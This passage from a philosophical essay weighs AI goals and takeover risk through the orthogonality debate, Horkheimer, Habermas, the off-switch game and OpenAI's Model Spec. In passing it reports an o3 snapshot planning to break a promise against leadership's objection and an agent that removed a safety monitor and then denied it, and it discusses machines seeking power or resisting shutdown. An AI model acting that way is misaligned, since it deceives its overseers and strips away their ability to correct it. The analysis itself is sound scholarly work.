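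They accept that such descriptions can still be useful, and a defender of Bostrom's thesis may say that the argument requires nothing more. Someone who says that a chess program wants to protect its queen will predict its moves better than someone who refuses to talk that way, and the program can win without wanting anything. Likewise, a machine that behaves in all circumstances as if it wants to stay on will be just as hard to switch off whether or not it really wants to.

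This reply deserves to be taken seriously, but it depends on the words "in all circumstances". Researchers fit a utility function to behaviour they have seen, whereas the risk argument relies on it to predict what a system would do if it could take control and get away with it, which nobody has seen. Two such fictions can fit all the behaviour seen so far and still give different predictions for that case. Similarly, "it wants to open chests" predicted what Langosco's agent did only until the researchers changed the mazes. To trust a fiction in new circumstances, we need some reason to think it will keep working there. Knowing what produces the behaviour would give us one, so the mechanistic question matters even to people who don't care whether goals are real.

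The fiction that a system maximises a utility function can also make the system look more dangerous than it is. If we had described each Claude Opus 5 agent in *Worse Together* as maximising the work it finished for its own user, we would have expected some agents to stop other people's jobs when computing time ran short, but none did. We could now add a dislike of interference to the utility function, but we would be inferring that dislike from the behaviour the function was supposed to predict.

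Adorno's warning therefore identifies a real weakness in the risk argument, though one can find it without critical theory. METR's time horizon also reduces something complicated to one number. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Fithian kept the concept, improved the estimates and recommended reading them alongside plots that show how well the number fits.

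Adorno's warning applies equally to more comforting descriptions. "It only imitates people" and "it is a hot mess" are concepts too, and both leave out some of what the o3 snapshots did. Researchers can't tell from the warning which omissions matter. To find out, they have to put a model in a situation where the descriptions lead to different predictions, preferably without the model detecting that it is a test.

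## Can reason judge ends, and would a machine that did so be safer?

Suppose a very capable machine had the final goal of counting the grains of sand on Boracay. If the orthogonality thesis is true, nobody can rely on a machine clever enough to be dangerous also being clever enough to see that this is a waste of time. Horkheimer thought that people could not use reason in its modern form to judge which goals are foolish, but that they had once expected more of it.

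### Why a cleverer machine might keep a foolish goal

Bostrom claims that intelligence and final goals can vary independently in almost every case. The exceptions are mostly paradoxical, such as a brilliant agent whose goal is to be stupid. For example, a chess program that loses to children and one that beats the world champion have the same goal, and the stronger program gives no more weight to its opponent's enjoyment than the weaker one does.

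An opponent may object that a sufficiently intelligent agent would work out what is worth doing, and that this knowledge would move it to act. But if Hume was right that beliefs move nobody without a desire, the knowledge alone would not be enough, and a machine could learn everything about ethics and still go on counting sand. Bostrom welcomed Hume's view as support for his position but did not rely on it, because even if a belief about what is good can move an agent by itself, a strong enough desire could outweigh it. For example, a man may believe that he should visit his mother in hospital, feel some pull to go, and still spend the afternoon fishing.

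### Müller and Cannon's dilemma

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the thesis but deny that it supports the standard argument that AI could lead to human extinction. They give that argument two premises:

1. People may realistically build a superintelligent AI, and they would be unable to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goal.

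Müller and Cannon think both premises are true only if "intelligence" means something different in each. People find the first premise plausible because they imagine a machine with every human mental ability, each to a greater degree. Müller and Cannon call this general intelligence, and it includes the ability to think about one's goals and revise them. The second premise is plausible for instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching given goals. Because the word has a different meaning in each premise, the argument doesn't prove its conclusion.

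A defender could try to use one meaning of "intelligence" throughout. If both premises are about general intelligence, the second looks doubtful. A woman raised to count sand could wonder why she was doing it and take up something else, and a more intelligent being should be at least as able to do so. If both premises are about instrumental intelligence, the first looks doubtful. AlphaGo plays the board game Go better than any human, but it threatens nobody because it considers only moves on the board. To become dangerous, it would have to realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that could realise such things wouldn't also realise that some things are more important than winning at Go, and they call the line between these thoughts arbitrary.

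They compare the two kinds of intelligence to a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out his orders, and a general, who has to keep deciding what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. But the general is still reasoning about means, since she gives up the battle in order to win the war. She could be an excellent general without asking whether the war was worth fighting.

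The line between thoughts the machine can and can't reach is also less arbitrary than Müller and Cannon suggest. To realise that it can't win when it is off, the machine only has to predict what happens when a player stops making moves. Predictions alone won't lead it to conclude that some things are more important than Go. Müller and Cannon expect defenders to rule out other thoughts too, such as that stabbing a human hurts them, so one should avoid it. But a machine that understood people at all would know that stabbing hurts them, and could use that fact in its plans without accepting that it should avoid stabbing anyone.

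### "Yes, but so what"

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He grants that a superintelligent machine could, and sometimes might, think about its final goal. But it needs a standard to compare that goal with another, and its current goal supplies one. A paperclip machine asked whether it would do better to preserve ecosystems works out which choice leads to more paperclips. A Go machine can answer "Yes, but so what" to a proof that killing everybody would break the Ten Commandments, even if it accepts the proof.

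Häggström adds that greater intelligence can make some conclusions harder to reach. A cleverer agent is less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because that is false. He thinks a Go machine would likewise reject the statement that killing all humans has negative utility, because to such a machine negative utility means fewer wins. This argument is unconvincing. A vegetarian who says that killing cattle is bad doesn't mean that it frustrates her goals, and a butcher can understand her without turning her claim into one about his own goals. A machine that understood English could do the same, and would then have to consider whether the statement is true in the sense people intend.

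Häggström argues that a superintelligent machine's intelligence alone would save us from it only if there were an objectively true morality, any sufficiently intelligent agent could discover it, and discovering it made the agent act on it. He calls this combination the Moral Realism Tall Order. He doubts it but doesn't claim to have refuted it, and he admits that his own case is partly circular. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors had asked him why a paperclip machine couldn't realise that ecosystems matter more. Häggström answered that a machine which changed its goal for that reason would never really have had the goal of maximising paperclips. But this answer assumes that a superintelligent machine can have a fixed final goal of that kind, which is the point in doubt.

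His conclusion about risk doesn't require certainty. Suppose someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 per cent if the Tall Order is false and at zero if it is true. If she gives the Tall Order a 30 per cent chance of being true, she should put the overall risk at 7 per cent.

Häggström is right that the standard argument contains no fallacy. A machine could predict, plan and understand people well enough to take control without finding a reason, by its own standards, to change its goal. But he also suggests that all intelligence is instrumental, which is harder to defend. He compares the machine's single-mindedness to that of a heroin addict who robs his old mother, but many addicts wish they didn't want heroin, and that wish is a judgment about an end.

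People also reason about what their ends consist of. A woman who wants to be a good friend may spend weeks deciding whether this requires her to reveal that her friend's fiancé is a liar. Being honest would be part of being a good friend, not a means to it. The philosopher David Wiggins argued in the 1970s that much practical reasoning is like this. Developers mostly give language models goals like "be helpful", which leave a lot more room for such reasoning than "make paperclips" does.

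Müller and Cannon's observation that people revise their goals is therefore relevant to what machines are likely to do, even though it doesn't expose a fallacy. Häggström passes on the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong's suggestion to picture a machine's changes of goal as a path through the space of possible goals and ask where such paths can end. They can end at almost any goal if the orthogonality thesis is right, but they all end at the same one if the Tall Order is right. There might also be a moderate number of end points, some good for people and some terrible, in which case developers would have to give the machine a starting goal that leads to a good one.

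### How near is this to objective reason?

Müller and Cannon's concept of general intelligence comes close to objective reason in one of Horkheimer's senses, the ability to find out which ends are reasonable in themselves. Like Horkheimer, they think an intelligence that can question everything except its purpose is in some way stunted.

Müller and Cannon claim less than Horkheimer did, however. He also used the phrase for an order in reality that ends can fit or fail to fit, whereas they rely only on the fact that people reflect on their goals and sometimes change them. This fact casts doubt on the idea of a machine whose goal never changes, but a machine that could change its goal wouldn't necessarily be safe, because it might reflect carefully and settle on something worse. To expect safety, we have to expect reflection to lead toward better goals, and an order that reason can discover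 would explain why it did.

The Tall Order is roughly this stronger idea broken into parts, at least two of which Horkheimer would have had trouble accepting. He didn't believe in any of the old systems that claimed to describe the order, and he conceded that reason had never really directed social reality, which suggests that knowing what is right often fails to move people.

### Habermas on agreement

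In *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981), Habermas looked for reason in how people talk to each other. He thought his teachers had been wrong to look for it in a single mind facing a world that it could either contemplate or control. He distinguished strategic action, which aims only at success, from communicative action, which aims at agreement on reasons that the others could accept.

Suppose a hospital manager says to a nurse, "Please take Saturday's night shift, because we're two people short." According to Habermas, anyone who says this seriously makes three validity claims, each of which the listener may challenge. If the nurse answers, "We aren't short, because Ahmed is back," she denies that his statement is true. If she answers, "I worked the last two weekends, so you shouldn't be asking me," she denies that his request is right by any norm they could both accept. If she answers,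 "You're only asking because I complained about you," she denies that he is sincere.

The manager can meet the first challenge by showing her the rota, and the second by pointing out that everyone else has worked three weekends. He can show his sincerity over time by how he treats her, but he can't prove it by argument. If he instead threatens to cancel her holiday, she will have a reason to obey and he may fill the shift, but the threat won't help her see whether the request is fair.

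When the norm itself is in dispute, Habermas asks whether everyone affected could freely accept the consequences of everyone following it. People's values differ and perhaps always will, but Habermas thought this test showed that Weber was wrong to infer that only personal decision could settle a dispute about what is right. A monk and a banker who never agree about how to live can still argue about a rule for sharing water in a drought, and each can recognise when a rule is unfair to the other.

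Habermas also thought he had avoided a return to metaphysics, because his test specifies how to argue and leaves the outcome open, so nobody has to know the order of the universe to apply it. Horkheimer could not criticise the government that proclaims conquest and achieves it by comparing its ideals with its conduct. Under Habermas's test, that ideal fails because the people the government conquers could not freely accept it.

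With Habermas's test, people can judge fewer ends than Horkheimer wanted reason to judge. If a town can afford either a hospital or a concert hall, its citizens can use the test to object that a plan sacrifices the sick or that nobody consulted the poor. If both plans pass, the citizens still have to decide how much they care about health and music. Habermas accepted this limit because he thought philosophers should leave questions about the good life to the people affected.

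One objection is that a person may refuse to argue. Habermas replied that anyone who argues against having to justify himself already relies on the rules of argument, much as he accused Horkheimer and Adorno of using reason to discredit reason. But a rich man who backs a dictator can avoid the contradiction by saying nothing, or he can argue in public purely for effect.

Another objection is that it is unclear whether agreement makes a norm right or only recognises that it is. If people would agree on a norm because they see that it is right, it was right before they discussed it, and something like objective reason has come back. If their agreement makes it right, we need to know why an agreement among ideal speakers has any authority over actual people who reject it. Habermas held the second view about morality. He eventually gave up a similar view about facts, accepting that a statement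 could survive every argument and still be false. There is also a problem with those affected who can't speak for themselves, such as infants and people not yet born, because others have to guess what they would accept and can easily guess in their own favour.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) makes a related argument about AI. He argues that theorists should look for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection, rather than try to identify the true morality and build it into machines. He warns that a machine can't learn what it ought to do just by studying how people behave, because people may be behaving badly. He also doubts that the choice of principles is independent of how engineers build the machine. Reinforcement learning, in which an agent maximises a total reward, suits a morality that maximises happiness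 better than one that gives each person rights that no total can override.

### Understanding a reason and acting on it

A machine taking part in the kind of conversation Habermas describes would have to understand reasons and also let them affect what it does. Müller and Cannon discuss a machine that sees that its goals are wrong but has no motivation to change them. Kant thought that a being with better insight into morality would also be more strongly motivated by it, and Hume denied this. Müller and Cannon ask whether a superintelligent machine with no motivation would be dangerous at all. It might not be, but a machine that lacked only moral motivation could still be strongly motivated to do something else, such as win at Go.

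Häggström dismisses the case of a machine that revises its goals but doesn't act on the new ones, because AI researchers use "goal" to mean whatever the machine acts towards. That definition settles what to call the machine's goal, but not which of a model's statements about ethics influence its behaviour.

The late snapshot of o3 planned to break a promise even though it recalled that OpenAI's leadership objected to this. A model's ability to give a good moral argument is therefore weak evidence that it will act on one. To get better evidence, researchers could give a model a sound objection to a task in some runs and an equally long but irrelevant objection in others. If the model abandoned the task equally often in both, it would be responding to the fact that somebody objected rather than to the reason they gave.

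### Would such an agent want less power?

A machine that reasons about ends and acts on its conclusions might be unsure of them, and Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, suggests that this uncertainty would make it less dangerous. He begins with puzzles about comparing populations, the best known of which is Parfit's mere addition paradox. The paradox compares three possible worlds. A number measures how good each life is, with zero for a life that is only just not worth living.

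- In the first, a million people have excellent lives at level 100.
- In the second, those million are at 101, and another 99 million have lives at level 1.
- In the third, all 100 million are at level 3.

The second world seems no worse than the first, since the original million are better off and the others have lives worth living. The third seems better than the second, because it contains more well-being and shares it equally. Yet many people are sure that the first is better than the third. These three judgments can't all be true, because if the first world is better than the third, and the third better than the second, then the first must be better than the second.

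In any consistent ranking, at least one of the three judgments is therefore false. Their probabilities of being false must add up to at least 1, so at least one is false with probability 1/3 or more. Eckersley proves that in any circle of n judgments, at least one is false with probability at least 1/n. He concludes that machines that make high-stakes decisions about people's lives should not have a utility function in the strict sense, because it would rank every pair of outcomes with complete confidence.

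He then offers two conjectures. The first, the "totalitarian convergence conjecture", is that powerful agents that are certain of an open-ended goal, one they always want more of, will almost always try to disempower other agents. The second, the "pluralistic non-convergence conjecture", is that powerful agents with uncertain goals will not do so unless the others are a probable threat to a wide range of goals. He proves neither, and supports them partly by comparison with totalitarian movements, whose leaders were often very sure they were right.

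The comparison is suggestive, but the second conjecture has a serious problem. Suppose a machine isn't sure whether it should end disease, protect wildernesses or make people happy. Money and influence would help with all three, so it can still be certain that it wants those. The convergence thesis is about agents with different goals, but it also applies to the different goals one undecided agent is considering. Uncertainty can even make power more attractive, because an agent that doesn't yet know what to aim at has a reason to keep its options open. Eckersley's exception is also wide, since people who can switch the machine off threaten nearly everything it might turn out to want.

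Uncertainty does restrain an agent that expects to learn from people what is good. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues made this argument in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). In a simplified version, a machine has a plan that it thinks is good with probability p. A good plan is worth 1 and a bad one −1, so going ahead is worth p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. The machine could instead let people decide, knowing that they approve bad plans and block good ones in a fraction e of cases. A blocked plan is worth 0, so asking is worth

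p(1 − e) − (1 − p)e = p − e.

Asking is better than going ahead if people make mistakes less often than the machine expects to (e < 1 − p). A machine that is 60 per cent sure of its plan will defer to people who are wrong less than 40 per cent of the time. One that is 95 per cent sure will defer only if they are wrong less than 5 per cent of the time. The restraint disappears as the machine becomes more confident, whether or not its confidence is justified.

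A machine that can reason about its goals can reject good ones as well as bad ones. Suppose that training gives 90 per cent of machines good goals, and that reflection corrects half of the bad goals but spoils a tenth of the good ones. The share of machines with good goals then falls from 90 to 86 per cent (81 + 5). If training had succeeded only half the time, the same reflection would have raised the share from 50 to 70 per cent. Reflection about ends is most useful in machines whose developers trained them poorly, and those developers may be the least able to check what goals the machines adopt.

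A machine could be a threat even if it was right about ethics. If its goal was to end malaria, it would have a reason to acquire laboratories and money, and power over governments if they kept getting in its way. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considered what would happen if the true morality were to maximise pleasure. A machine that acted on it would turn as much matter as it could into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram, and human brains are very unlikely to be that. He suggested a compromise in which people keep the Milky Way. Since a machine could kill us by acting on a correct morality, people who want to survive need it to have other goals as well.

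An agent that followed Habermas would have a different reason for restraint. It would not take over, even for an excellent purpose, because the people affected had not agreed to it. Becoming surer of the purpose would not weaken this reason. Habermas insisted that people must actually have the discussion, but a machine that was good at predicting people might simulate it instead and announce what everyone would have accepted. This requirement would be the easiest part of his theory for a powerful machine to skip.

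### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI took a position on these questions in its Model Spec, its public description of how it wants its models to behave. On 29 October 2026, it reorganised the document around five values. Models should be faithful to what people intend, minimise harm, be honest and open, strengthen people's ability to choose for themselves, and act with care. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company explains that it wants models to use good judgment where their instructions don't cover a situation, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct applications within them, and users direct the model's work.

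Suppose a user asks for help with an angry email to her boss. Finding the right words is reasoning about means. But OpenAI, in a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), also wants the model to consider whether she would regret sending it, and whether a harder choice would better serve her "deeper commitments". That is reasoning about ends, though the ends are hers. The model may raise these considerations, but it should not treat its prediction of what she will eventually decide as a decision she has already made. OpenAI warns that a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants undermines human agency. Weber similarly said that teachers could show students what an aim involves and what it conflicts with, but had to leave the choice to them.

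Other ends come from outside the model, and it may not replace them. They include the five values, the firm safety boundaries and the order of authority among OpenAI, developers and users. Mowshowitz reports that the model must also support people's attempts to oversee, correct or shut it down. It should say when it disagrees with a decision, which lets it question these ends openly but not overrule them.

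OpenAI had given its reasons in March, in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). It wrote that benefiting humanity is its own goal, not one it wants models to "pursue autonomously". If it trained models to obey only the instructions it considered good for society, it would be ruling on morality for a very large number of people. In one of its examples, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The model should write the plan without first demanding an ethical justification, which is the same rule Weber's accountant followed when she kept the distillery's books.

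In the same post, OpenAI wrote that "intelligence alone does not tell you what tradeoffs to make" in ethics. This is close to what Weber said about science, and it is one of the company's reasons for publishing a document that people can dispute. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has asked the public where they disagree with the balance it struck. Habermas would probably have welcomed this, but he would also have pointed out that people can only object to the rules, while the company decides whether to change them.

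The arrangement is clearly safer in one respect than having a machine defer only while it is unsure, because the duty to accept correction doesn't shrink as the model grows more confident. The duty therefore guards against the model's moral errors and against a model that seeks power in order to do good. It offers much less protection if the people giving the corrections are wrong.

It also works only if the model acts on it. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach a model little about hard cases. He also regrets that OpenAI cut back its guidance on loving humanity, as though loving humanity were a matter of style. A model could understand all five values without caring about any of them. OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully reflect the document. Constantin notes that a week before the company published the new version, it said that one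 of its agents had removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.
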